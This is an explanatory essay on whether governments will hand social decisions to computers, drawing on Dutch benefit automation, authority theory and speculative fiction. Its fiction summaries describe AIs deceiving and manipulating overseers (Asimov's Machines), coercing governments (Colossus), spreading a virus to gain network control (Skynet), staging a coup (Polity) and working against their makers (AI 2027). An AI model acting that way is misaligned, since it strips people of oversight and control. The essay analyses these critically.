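# Will governments hand social decisions to computers, and why might leaders want them to?

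## What does it mean to hand a social decision to a computer?

A social decision is one that binds or affects many people, such as who gets a benefit, what the law says or how public money is spent. For decades, novelists and commentators have argued that governments and scientific bodies will let computers make such decisions, and that political leaders will have their own reasons to agree. Part of this has already happened. Dutch civil servants began processing student grants by computer in the mid-1960s, and by 2014 computers decided most Dutch claims for child benefit. People disagree about how far the handover will go, why leaders would want it, and whether it would be good.

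### Five degrees of handover

Parents in the Netherlands have a right to child benefit until the child turns 18. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how claims are handled. The municipality registers the birth and passes the data to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit. The agency's software prepares an application, the parents check it, and either a computer or an official then decides. In 2014, when the scheme had just under 2 million claimants, computers made 77% of the decisions. Officials made the rest, either because the system had marked the case as a fraud risk or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the facts.

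A computer can play a small or a large part in deciding whether a family keeps this money. At the least, it stores facts such as the child's date of birth and the family's address, and an official reads them and decides. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch student grants began this way. The first machines held data on the student and printed the letter after an officer had decided.

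The computer can also recommend a decision, such as stopping a payment, which an official then accepts or refuses. This is a decision aid, because a person still signs. By the early 1980s the student grants officers had little left to do except accept or reject the computer's proposals, and in practice they pressed a button to accept.

A bigger change comes when decisions are automated, meaning they take effect without a person judging the case unless someone objects. A Dutch law of 1986 introduced this for student grants. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person assessed the application only if the student formally objected. Most child benefit decisions in 2014 were also automated. The amount changes when a child turns 6 or 12, but parents receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it, which makes it harder for them to object.

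If the computer decides alone, no official is there to hear the family. The Dutch systems generally don't go this far, since citizens can still appeal, but on particular points they do. A speeding driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing used to have a chance of a lower fine from the public prosecutor. Bovens and Zouridis report that the law no longer allowed this reduction under the system introduced in 1990.

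Finally, the computer can write the rule by which officials or machines decide cases. It may draft a law for a legislature to adopt. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that the first law written entirely by AI passed in Brazil in 2023. Software may also derive the rule from past cases. At the Dutch tax authority, computers decided about 90% of 11 million annual returns, and fixed fraud-risk rules selected the rest for an official to check. According to Zouridis and his co-authors, data analysis was to replace those rules as well.

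These degrees do not form a strict ranking, because an official can apply a machine-written rule by hand. A common vocabulary, which came out of the debate on military robots, does not capture this. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal scholar Danaher applies it to tax enforcement. With a human "in the loop", software selects people for audit only when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", it works through the data unprompted and issues recommendations or even summonses, and officials choose whether to carry them out. With the human "out of the loop", the software does all of this without officials. All three labels describe the human's role in a single case, but not who decided what counts as suspicious.

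### Formal and real authority

In nearly all of these arrangements, a minister or a parliament could change its mind. Delegation means letting someone or something else decide while keeping at least the legal power to take the decision back. A person overrides a system by rejecting or reversing what it recommends or decides. How much these legal powers matter depends on who effectively controls the decisions. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they model how someone can have one without the other.

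A superior and a subordinate in their model face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Some are so bad that a blind choice is worse than doing nothing. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she approves his proposal, since her alternative is a guess. Her expected payoff is

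E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, α (above 0 and at most 1) is the share of that value she can expect when he gets his favourite instead, and g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself. The subordinate's choice stands with probability (1 − E)·e. To put invented numbers on it: if an official has time to study one file in ten, and the software has a usable proposal in 95% of cases, the software settles about 86% of them (0.9 × 0.95), although the official may lawfully overrule every one. Overload and urgency both push real authority downwards, and a benefits office with a backlog suffers from both.

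The model only partly fits computers. One of Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for giving a subordinate formal authority is that he will work harder to gather information if nobody can overrule him. That reason applies to a person with his own career and comforts, but a program doesn't need the incentive. (They use "delegation" only for this transfer of formal authority, which is narrower than the sense used here.) Their explanation of rubber-stamping applies to computers much better, as long as one asks whose aims the software serves, because α depends on that. Schneier and Sanders describe a programme in which the US Medicare agency pays vendors to use AI to reject "wasteful" treatment requests quickly, and point out that the same technology could just as well speed up approvals. An official who lacks the time to check such a system's output ends up serving whichever aim the contract rewards.

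Besides lacking time, officials may hesitate to override a computer because they doubt their own understanding of the matter, as Bailey (2016) notes in *Welcoming Our New Algorithmic Overlords?*. He asks how likely a judge is to free a defendant with a high risk score. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, would also discourage overrides.

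### Where the discretion goes

Besides the official and the computer, Bovens and Zouridis consider the people who design the system. Their account of the Dutch student grants is still the clearest description of how these designers gain power.

Before automation, the grants officers were what Michael Lipsky in 1980 called street-level bureaucrats, meaning officials who deal with citizens in person and have wide discretion over what they give or refuse. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a young woman less than a young man, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

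Computers removed this latitude bit by bit, and each step required another. To print decisions from templates, the agency needed fixed categories of outcome. These led to a standard method of assessment, which settled in advance which facts mattered, so a form could collect them. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff mostly enter data into the computer. Later, applicants entered their own data and agencies linked their registers. The organisation then began to turn into a system-level bureaucracy, where staff handle individual cases only if a citizen complains, and the system's designers are the central figures.

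Automation moved discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Statutes contain vague terms, and designers have to turn each one into a condition that a program can test. In the student grants system, an administrative court later rejected the designers' interpretation of the travel expenses scheme. A designer's misreading applies to everyone in the scheme, whereas a caseworker's harms the people whose cases they handle. Bovens and Zouridis regard designers' choices as closer to drafting law than to applying it, and they note that the older safeguards, such as a superior's signature or an appeal to a court, developed around officials who judged individual cases.

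When Zouridis and two colleagues returned to the subject in 2020, they found that the legal structure still required ministers and top managers to approve any new application. But at the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers steered much of the software's development, even though they worked in a separate building from the main operation and had no formal power to make decisions. The child benefit and income tax systems had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could hardly trace their decision rules, so a minister who wanted to change a rule would have trouble finding it.

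The account is limited to "decision factories", large central agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and isn't meant to describe teaching or nursing. Zouridis and colleagues also cite later research which found that Dutch inspectors behaved strategically to protect their latitude, and that front-line discretion in some agencies had become hidden rather than moved elsewhere. The old discretion had its own faults, as the sewing and the car show. A study that Bovens and Zouridis cite found that decisions became legally sounder when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. The middle stage, with a person at the screen, may therefore be the worst of the three stages.

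Sociologists call this way of running an organisation algocracy. Aneesh's *Technologically Coded Authority* (2002) was an early work on the idea, and his book *Virtual Migration* followed in 2006. In Danaher's summary, prices structure and constrain what people do in a market, laws and regulations do so in a bureaucracy, and algorithms do so in an algocracy. Danaher limits the term to public decisions and says explicitly that he does not mean computers seizing power. People may remain involved at every step. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. Workers still fetch the goods, but they cannot find anything without the software. A benefits office can become just as dependent on software while officials still sign every letter.

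### Three claims and one argument

Writers on this subject often don't distinguish between the claims that governments will hand social decisions to computers, that leaders would want this, and that it would be good. Any one of these claims can be true without the other two.

The Dutch grants show that a system-level bureaucracy can appear without any leader wanting it or anyone showing that it is a good thing. Politicians approved the changes in regulations and the spending on computers, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, there was never an explicit debate about whether the transformation was desirable.

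In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, the computer scientist Ford (2020) accepts AI in what he calls mechanism, such as measuring a car's speed, but rejects it in policy, such as deciding whether the driver deserves suspicion. He understands the temptation to use it for policy, because people are glad to leave hard decisions to others and can blame the machine if it turns out to be wrong. He still concludes that AI should not even recommend a policy, and he wants its influence on policy made illegal. In a country that took his advice, leaders could still want to hand policy decisions to AI, but they would not do it.

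Zarsky, a writer on data mining whom Danaher discusses, gives an argument for recommendations that have no motive behind them. Officials bring their prejudices to decisions about whom to search or investigate, he argues, so automating those decisions could protect minorities. He suspects that this is one reason for the unease about automation, since a privileged majority can count on human officials to favour it. If he is right, automation would do the most good where influential people have the least reason to ask for it. Danaher does not endorse the argument, because designers can write their own biases into the code, though he thinks care could reduce them.

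The case that leaders will hand over joins the motive to the prediction. In its general form it has four premises.

1. Computers become able to make social decisions. In the weak sense, that software can issue a decision at all, the Dutch student grants settled this in 1986. Whether software judges better than people do is a separate matter, and comparisons of human and machine judgement have to decide it, in government and also in science, where institutions choose what to fund and publish.
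2. Deciding is costly to leaders. The cost that writers stress most is blame, and the premise fails if voters rarely punish leaders for the decisions they make.
3. Handing over lowers that cost. Experiments on whom people blame when a computer decided bear on this directly, as does the fate of politicians whose algorithms failed. So does everything else a leader would gain or give up, since a saving in blame could cost too much in control.
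4. Nothing stops them. What citizens will put up with and what the law permits are the tests here.

Therefore leaders will hand social decisions to computers.

Speculative fiction can show how the four premises might work together, but it can't show that any of them is true. The same conclusion could also follow without the premises about cost. If offices adopt systems piecemeal, as the Dutch grants agency did, a government could lose control of its decisions without any leader having considered whether it should. Whether the conclusion fits what governments had handed over by late 2026 depends on how much of the decision the computer makes. Schneier and Sanders think that people are already governed "with" AI and will not be fully governed "by" it any time soon. On that view, the conclusion already holds if computers only need to recommend, but it is far from true if they must decide everything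 alone.

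## How has speculative fiction argued that governments will hand over?

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four Machines direct production in the four regions of Earth, and unemployment, famine and war have ended. People follow the Machines because "it was the wisest course and men knew it". When small losses appear, Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that a society of industrialists is disobeying the Machines to discredit them. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, thinks the Machines caused the losses themselves to ease those industrialists out of posts where they might do harm. In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), a giant computer called Multivac already has most of the information it needs to settle every US election, so it questions one representative citizen about the rest. The citizen, a clerk named Norman Muller, tells his wife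 that the responsibility is too great. According to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, the government's aim is to end partisan politics and wasteful spending.

D. F. Jones applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Colossus* (1966), in which the president of the United States of North America puts a computer in sole command of the country's missiles. According to a synopsis at Worlds Without End, its designers left out emotion so that it would decide more quickly and logically. The government also sees the fact that nobody can interfere with the computer afterwards as a safeguard. In *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, Dellinger (2019) describes the president as eager to switch Colossus on and its chief designer, Charles Forbin, as having misgivings. Colossus soon links itself to Guardian, its Soviet counterpart, and the two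 use their missiles to make both governments obey. All attempts at sabotage fail. In the sequels, some people worship Colossus and rebels disable it, but Forbin then helps revive it because hostile Martians have arrived.

### Seven handovers since 2000

In the film *Terminator 3* (2003), a general gives up control reluctantly. A computer virus is spreading through civilian and military networks, and the Pentagon presses Robert Brewster, an Air Force general, to let a defence program called Skynet into the networks to remove it. He doubts that Skynet is ready, but he gives the order. Skynet itself spread the virus, and it uses its new access to start a nuclear war. Because it runs on computers all over the world, there is no central machine to switch off.

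The US television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) takes three seasons to reach a similar moment. After the attacks of September 2001, the government commissions the Machine, a system that watches everyone for signs of terrorism. Its designer, Harold Finch, fears officials would misuse it, so he makes it give them only a person's identity number, and human agents have to find out the rest. A private company, Decima, has a rival system, Samaritan, without these limits. Decima secretly sponsors a violent anti-surveillance group, then stages a bombing and frames the group for it. Officials then give Samaritan the country's surveillance feeds, and it begins to choose its own targets. Finch can stop it only by releasing a virus that harms other networks too.

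In Neal Asher's Polity novels, which began with *Gridlinked* in 2001, AIs seize power without any leader choosing to hand it over. In Asher's history of this universe, rival states use AI for gain, and the AIs then take over in a "relatively bloodless coup" called the Quiet War. SF Encyclopedia's *Asher, Neal* describes the result as a galaxy-wide imperium under AI government. According to Goodreads' *Polity Agent Quotes*, when a catastrophe calls for quick decisions, the AIs allow for a human death toll that depends on a factor called "pigheadedness". Letson (2023), in *Russell Letson Reviews War Bodies by Neal Asher*, finds their ruthlessness troubling, though he notes that they are fighting a war of survival. Human separatists rebel against the AIs but fail to overthrow them.

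In Neal Shusterman's novel *Scythe* (2016), an AI called the Thunderhead, which grew out of cloud computing, has replaced every government. People trust it because nobody can corrupt it, but they keep one decision for themselves. Natural death has ended, so human officials called scythes limit the population by choosing whom to kill. The Thunderhead may not interfere with them, and all the corruption in the novel is among humans.

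In Nick Harkaway's novel *Gnomon* (2017), a system called the Witness polices Britain. As Bailey (2019) describes it in *Can Algorithms Run Things Better Than Humans?*, more than 500 million cameras, microphones and other sensors feed algorithms that look for early signs of crime, and the system can send human inspectors to intervene before a crime happens. The narrator assures readers that all citizens understand what this security is worth. Readers later learn that a secret group has been tampering with the Witness's supposedly objective decisions, which the group says is necessary to maintain order.

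In the short story "The State Machine" (2020), by the Sri Lankan author Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, an all-knowing AI governs, according to Future Tense (2020). Slate's *Under Gaze of Big Mother* (2020), a response to the story by an expert on machine learning, adds that this government regularly changes the constitution and the laws. That could make power harder to take back, because a parliament that delegates a decision normally relies on the constitution to let it change its mind, and here it has given away the constitution too.

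*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a forecast written as a story. A fictional US company, OpenBrain, lets its AI systems do more and more of its research, while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. In the autumn of 2027, a leak reveals evidence that the newest system is working against its makers. A committee of executives and officials has to choose between slowing down and keeping the lead over China, and the story has an ending for each choice. If the committee carries on, officials come to depend on the next system's advice, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. If it slows down, the developers build systems they can supervise, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

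| Work | Who hands over | Pressure | What they give up | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity novels (from 2001) | Rival states, without intending to | Each wants an advantage over the others | Government as a whole | Rebels try and fail |
| *Terminator 3* (2003) | A general, at the Pentagon's urging | A virus in military networks | The networks and the weapons on them | No |
| *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) | US officials | A bombing that the vendor staged | Surveillance feeds and, in effect, the choice of targets | Only by destroying the system |
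| *Scythe* (2016) | Humanity in general | Distrust of corruptible rulers | Everything except the choice of who dies | Nobody seriously tries |
| *Gnomon* (2017) | British society | Wish for security | Privacy and much of policing | Hard to tell, since a secret group steers the system |
| "The State Machine" (2020) | Society, before the story begins | Belief that software is impartial, on Slate's reading | Laws and the constitution | Only under rules that the AI can change |
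| *AI 2027* (2025) | A company and the US government | Race with China | AI research, then strategy | In one ending |

### Why the characters agree

Emergencies leave leaders little time to compare alternatives. Brewster has to choose while the networks are failing, and the officials in *Person of Interest* have just seen a bombing. But in both works, whoever gains from the handover also caused the emergency. The officials are victims of a fraud, so their consent is weak evidence of what leaders would want if they knew the facts. Still, a frightened leader could plausibly accept terms he would refuse when calm.

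Distrust of politicians supports a much broader handover, and Asimov's Calvin argues for one. In "Evidence", the story before "The Evitable Conflict", a political opponent accuses Byerley, who is running for mayor, of being a robot. Calvin thinks a robot would make the best possible ruler. She says its built-in laws would prevent it from harming people, and it would be incapable of tyranny, corruption, stupidity or prejudice. Byerley objects that a robot's brain might not be adequate to the job. She answers that it would have advisers, and that no human brain can govern without help either. Asimov could also imagine citizens resenting such a ruler. In "The Life and Times of Multivac" (Asimov, 1976, in *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 1*), the computer judges so objectively that trials need no prosecution or defence, and the main character thinks of this as a "tyranny of absolute justice".

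Essayists have made the same case outside fiction. Bailey asks whether people who approve of rule by experts shouldn't prefer rule by impartial computers. He quotes James Hughes, who runs a think tank on emerging technologies and regards bureaucracies as already being algorithms, so that automating them "simply removes bureaucrats and paper". In *Who makes the better leader*, Buckup (2017) returns to "Franchise" after the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election. He reports the complaint that voters are ignorant because informing themselves isn't worth the effort, but he doesn't conclude that machines should rule. He argues that people who put their faith in data assume every question has one smart solution, while populists assume the people have one will, and neither group sees any need for debate. The response in Slate rejects a premise of the argument, calling the belief that digital logic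 cannot be biased a myth.

Distrust can explain why citizens would want a computer to govern them, but not why politicians would agree to give up their own power. The fiction mostly avoids this difficulty by starting after the handover. "Franchise" takes place about forty years after Americans stopped going to the polls, and *Scythe* begins long after the last government has gone.

*Gnomon* gives rulers a better reason to hand over decisions. Citizens accept the Witness because it keeps them safe and treats everyone alike, and the secret group can steer it without having to defend its choices in public. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the group has real authority while the computer appears to decide. Asimov wrote a comic version in "The Machine That Won the War" (1961). Everyone believes that Multivac's calculations won a war, but three leaders confess to one another that each falsified his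 part of the process, and that the last of them made the final decisions by tossing a coin.

Some people would hand over decisions to have less to do. Future Tense recounts a joke by Fuzz Hogan, who worked at the think tank New America, that voters should hand their decisions to an AI that combined what Twitter, Facebook, Google and Amazon know about them, since it would at least be better informed about the minor offices on the ballot. In "The Evitable Conflict", one regional official calls his own job largely a sinecure, and another describes the Machine as a labour-saving device that his region could do without, "if we had to". If Calvin is right about the Machines, the second official is mistaken. Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003) gives this motive to employers. A burger chain uses software to direct its staff through headsets, one small task at a time, and other firms copy it because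 it saves money. The government has little part in this until it has to house the people who have lost their jobs.

Making decisions can also be frightening. The president in *Colossus* is glad to be rid of the burden, as Muller would be in "Franchise". The historian Jill Lepore uses the term "the Artificial State" for government that replaces democratic judgement with prediction. Collapse of Industrial Civilization's *Government Without Consent in an Age of Collapse* (2026), a blog post about her book, describes it as a fantasy of escape from the burdens of self-government. These characters come closest to the premise that making decisions harms leaders. But they suffer from fear and strain, and none of them hands over decisions to stop voters from punishing him.

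Blame does appear in "The Evitable Conflict", at a lower level. When part of a canal caves in, Villafranca, the engineer in charge, says he followed the Machine's answer faithfully. His superiors run his data through the Machine again and get a different answer. They offer him a subordinate post, and he quits. One official remarks that Villafranca would hardly blame himself. If Calvin's theory is correct, the Machine did mislead him.

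Rivalry between states can push even a leader who distrusts the computer to hand over decisions, because refusing is also risky. The committee in *AI 2027* has evidence against its own system but still has to consider what China will do with a stolen copy of an earlier one. Asher's states need only believe that their neighbours are gaining from AI, whether or not they think AI government is wise. Rivalry also makes a handover harder to reverse, because a government that switched off its system alone would immediately lose its advantage and could only hope that its rival would do the same.

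### What a story can prove

A story can show how a series of sensible decisions might lead to an outcome nobody chose. In "The Evitable Conflict", each region has ordinary reasons to follow its Machine, and nobody votes to give up control of the economy. Calvin also explains how people could keep the right to override a computer even after using it has stopped having any effect. Whenever an executive disobeys, the Machine includes his disobedience in the data for the next problem and adjusts its instructions to allow for it. Suppose an executive always produces a tenth less than the Machine tells him to. The Machine can ask for a ninth more than is needed, and he will then produce exactly the right amount. This works only if the Machine can predict him accurately, which Asimov can simply assume because he is writing fiction.

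Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. Her reply overlooks that people could at least argue about economic policy and change it, however poorly they understood the economy, whereas the Machines conceal what they are doing.

Showing that something could happen doesn't show that it is likely. Suppose a plot depends on six events, each with an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened. The chance of all six is only about 26% (0.8⁶). Each detail that makes a scenario more vivid also makes it less likely. A government might still hand over decisions by some other route, so the low odds of a single plot don't make the outcome itself unlikely. The seven works describe several different routes, but they are not seven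 independent pieces of evidence, because writers read one another and choose routes that make good stories.

That choice favours sudden and total transfers. A film needs a scene in which someone gives the order, and a novel about a whole society has more to work with if the computer runs everything. Slow changes are harder to dramatise, such as the automation of Dutch student grants or the loss of influence through many small replacements, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment, although *Manna* and the Polity's history come close to depicting the latter. Writers also prefer disasters. Lepore told Scientific American that the Artificial State in science fiction is "nearly always a nightmare". The number of fictional catastrophes is therefore weak evidence of how often real delegation would go wrong.

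Fiction can also mislead in the other direction, by assuming that the computer is good at its job. Asimov's Machines cannot knowingly harm humanity, and nobody can corrupt the Thunderhead, because their authors made them that way. In "The Evitable Conflict", a researcher admits that no human can check the Machines, since engineers used each generation to design the next, about ten times over. A real government would have to decide whether to trust such a system without an author's guarantee. The event that inspired "Franchise" suggests that people can be slow to trust a computer. Buckup recounts that the Univac computer correctly predicted a landslide for Eisenhower in the 1952 presidential election. All the surveys had pointed to a closer race, so the engineers distrusted the result and held it back until traditional methods confirmed it.

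*AI 2027* answers some of these objections by giving dates and describing a mechanism that connects one event to the next. In its scenario, once AI systems can write software better than the best human programmers, the companies that own them use them to develop better systems faster. *AI 2027* puts the arrival of such a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, which was still five months away in October 2026, and the committee's choice in autumn 2027. Readers can check whether these events happen on time and measure how much AI speeds up AI research along the way, whereas they have no comparable way to check *Scythe*.

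The dates that are easiest to check concern what AI can do, though, so they test only the premise that computers become able to make social decisions. The authors could be right that a superhuman coder will exist by March 2027 but wrong about how officials would then behave, and if the coder is late, the mechanism might still operate a few years later. They make no firm prediction about the committee's decision, since they wrote one ending for each choice. Their most testable political claim is that fear of a rival would push officials to keep using a system after finding evidence that it was working against them.

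## Is better judgement a reason to let computers decide?

The idea that computers might govern better than politicians is almost as old as the computer. On 28 December 1948, Le Monde published "Towards the governing machine", an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican theologian with an interest in logic. He was writing about *Cybernetics*, published two months earlier, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a science of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), hardly any true computers existed at the time, and none in France. Dubarle still thought a machine might one day make up for the obvious failings of politicians and their institutions.

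The argument from competence is that computers should make social decisions because they would decide better than people do. It is mainly about whether a handover would be good. It also gives leaders a motive to hand decisions over, but only if those leaders benefit from good decisions.

### From gun-aiming to government

Dubarle reasoned from machines that existed or seemed close. His article, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), mentions anti-aircraft devices that predicted where a pilot would fly next, taking into account that he knew he was under fire. It also mentions a possible machine that could play chess better than an average player. If one machine could forecast how people would behave and another could choose the best move against an opponent, a larger one might do both for a state. For example, it could collect facts about production and markets and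 work out how the situation would probably develop, given the measures open to the government. Dubarle compared governing to the games that the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed, though with many players and incomplete rules.

A state that owned such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game at once. Dubarle thought it could, without using force, leave anyone else with a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan. But its forecasts would have to stay true after people had reacted to events, and people change how they play when they see the results. His example was the Gallup polls, which had just failed to predict President Truman's election. He thought the game could be stable only if most players either did not understand what was going on and were exploited by those who did, or willingly deferred to a few leaders. In both cases, the machine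 would be accurate partly because people had lost influence.

Dubarle feared a world state that kept the masses statistically happy through deliberate injustice. Triclot reports that by 1950 Dubarle was less alarmed, because he thought the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist. According to Triclot's *Has the cyber-world become a reality?*, one of Wiener's principles was that governing machines are an illusion.

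In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener argues that the danger lies in the people who would rely on such machines. He warns that a machine that cannot learn does literally what it is told, so people must examine how it works before they let it decide anything. A machine that learns may make decisions that people would neither have made themselves nor accept. Anyone who shifts his responsibility onto either kind, he says, will find it coming back to him. He extends the warning to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he regards as machines made of people. He thinks none of them will give the right answers to people who ask the wrong questions. A machine's skill is therefore only part of the case for using it, since it can answer a question extremely well even if nobody has checked that the question is the right one.

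### What better judgement would look like

Governments soon tried to plan with computers. *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance* (Hughes, 2018) describes how the Soviet planning agency, Gosplan, set out in the 1960s to computerise the economic information passing between enterprises and government. Some of the new cybernetics institutes never got a computer. Collecting the information for a single plan took years, and everyone knew that the figures enterprises reported were useless. Economists of the Austrian school had argued since before the war that planners could never gather information as well as markets do through prices.

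Hughes thinks large companies now show that planning is feasible. Walmart runs more than 11,000 stores in 27 countries, and its software forecasts demand from live sales data, reorders stock and tells lorry drivers which routes to take. He describes the system it manages as bigger than the economies of 157 countries. Live sales data addresses the Soviet problem of slow and false data. But Walmart's overriding aim is profit, which its accounts measure, while a health ministry has several competing aims and can't judge its success from its accounts.

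By 2019 the argument from competence had also become an argument about duty, which held that officials owe the public the best decisions their abilities and resources allow. This duty covers their methods as well as their effort, so if a computer were provably better at some decision, they would have to consult it unless they had an overriding reason not to. The philosopher Jason Brennan supplied a supporting principle, that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property through incompetent decisions. Officials would have to take the computer's advice seriously but would not have to obey it, and the duty to consult it would arise only if the system were ethical as well as accurate.

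Research on human judgement gives this argument some support. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts became more confident as their expertise grew, but not more accurate, and he could find no field in which they clearly beat even crude statistical extrapolation. In a review of 136 studies comparing experts' judgements with mechanical ones, the mechanical methods did better in about half, and most of the others showed little difference. Hughes cites research in which automated selection was 50% more accurate than people at picking the best job candidates. He concedes that sentencing algorithms have been less successful at reducing judges' biases, because the data on reoffending reflect a racist society.

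Errors of reasoning can also be expensive. A study of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania found that the best ones were usually small, and the Gates Foundation then spent $1.7 billion on creating small schools. But the worst schools also tended to be small, because averages over fewer pupils vary more. Good statistical software would have allowed for this, but a program that only looked for what the top schools had in common would have made the same mistake as the foundation.

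Evidence of this kind is weaker for high politics than for hiring. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, rivals on the subject, agreed that people develop reliable intuition only where events are regular and they can practise for a long time. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. But software that learns from past cases needs regularity too, so a computer could beat the experts at such forecasting and still be wrong most of the time. Dubarle described the same difficulty when he wrote that the rules of the game change while people are playing it.

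It is also hard to prove that a computer's foreign policy was better than the alternatives, because someone has to estimate what would have happened under each of them and then say which outcome was best. Defenders of the duty to consult reply that if nobody can easily tell whether the computer chose the best option, nobody can easily tell that it did much damage either. This reply undermines their own argument, because the duty begins only when someone has shown that the computer is better.

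### Sætra's magical decision box

The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra avoids the problem of proof by assuming that the computer is better. Technocracy usually means rule by experts in science and technology. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) argues for a version in which AI replaces the experts, while people still decide what society should aim for. His first premise is that a society should evaluate policies by its fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find out what these are. The second is that it should adopt the policies that do best by those values. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out the best policies in certain areas, including complex economic and social questions. He concludes that AI should have the power to find and carry out policies in those areas. He didn't think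 the AI of 2020 could run such a system, and he says readers can consider his paper "null and void" until the third premise comes true.

To keep engineering out of the discussion, Sætra imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. It has clearly outperformed human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He then considers five objections to letting the box govern.

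On one reading of Aristotle, people fulfil their nature by taking part in politics, so they might be dissatisfied with government by computer even if its policies were excellent. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few citizens are politically active now. He thinks ordinary people would find it easier to join a debate about values than one about policy details.

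People may also refuse to accept a government as legitimate unless they take part in it. According to Sætra, the box would make citizens more equal than any democracy does, because everyone could debate values and nobody would make policy. Citizens could also help to design the software. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped to design an algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. But the people who run and use a food charity broadly share its purpose, while taxpayers often want opposite things from the tax system.

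Another objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing, because they have no morality. Sætra points out that, taken literally, this would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance, and that a machine that cannot be moral can't be corrupt either. This answers the objection as he words it, but not a narrower objection to computers making decisions that weigh some people's wellbeing against that of others. A tax policy has to do this, while brake assistance serves an aim that every driver shares.

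People also can't see how the computer reaches its decisions. Sætra would judge it by its results, and he compares this to politicians relying on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Danaher, whose account of algocracy Sætra discusses, rejects the comparison. He argues that the faults of existing governments don't justify allowing the same faults in a more serious form. Sætra admits that people know roughly how human leaders go wrong, whereas a computer might make mistakes that nobody could detect or correct.

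Sætra's last objection concerns accountability. Ministers answer for their officials because they are assumed to control them, but nobody could assume that ministers controlled the AI. Sætra suggests the law could hold the AI's producers responsible, or a human council could supervise it. But if the council's members can't follow the AI's reasoning, they have to judge it by its results, and the results of a school reform, for example, may take years to appear and may have other causes.

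Sætra accepts an AI technocracy only if people keep control of society's basic values, supervise the AI and can fall back on human decisions if it fails. These conditions matter more for real AI than for the box, because real AI has makers, most of whom want to make a profit. A system that did not stay within the limits people set would not meet these conditions, however good its forecasts were. Sætra also leaves out privacy, bias and the loss of freedom, so his defence is incomplete even if all five replies succeed. The University of Oslo describes him as arguing that people who value human involvement in politics might need new and stronger defences of it.

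### Two budgets that save equal numbers of lives

Sætra needs people to settle their values before the computer looks for the best policy. Political scientists have objected that democratic politics doesn't work in that order, because citizens use debates and elections to work out what they want, and can change their minds later. Software usually learns by comparing its answers with known outcomes, as when a bank's program learns from old loans which borrowers failed to repay. No such record shows which abortion laws were correct, because citizens disagree about what would make a law correct. On this view, a decision is good mainly because people reached it by procedures they accept and can use again to reverse it.

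Accurate predictions help a government choose only up to a point. In an invented example, a country can afford to improve emergency care in only one of two regions, and a computer correctly predicts that improving care in either region would save 100 lives a year.

| | North (1 million people) | South (4 million people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable deaths a year now | 200 (20 per 100,000) | 1,600 (40 per 100,000) |
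| Under the northern budget | 100 (10 per 100,000) | 1,600 (40 per 100,000) |
| Under the southern budget | 200 (20 per 100,000) | 1,500 (37.5 per 100,000) |

People who accept the computer's forecast can still disagree about which budget to choose. Someone who only counts lives has no reason to prefer either. Someone who wants the largest cut in each resident's risk will choose the North, where the risk falls by 10 per 100,000 instead of 2.5. Someone who wants to help the worse-off region will choose the South.

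Suppose a computer must choose between a budget forecast to save 100 lives in the North and one forecast to save 100 in the South. Somebody has to tell it how much a life in each region counts. A better forecast can change the number of lives, but not these weights. If a new forecast shows that the southern budget would save 110 lives, a person who gives a northern life more than 1.1 times the weight of a southern one, perhaps because earlier governments neglected the North, would still choose the northern budget. No gain in accuracy could show that this weighting is mistaken. Skill at forecasting what a budget will do is therefore not evidence of skill at choosing what it should achieve.

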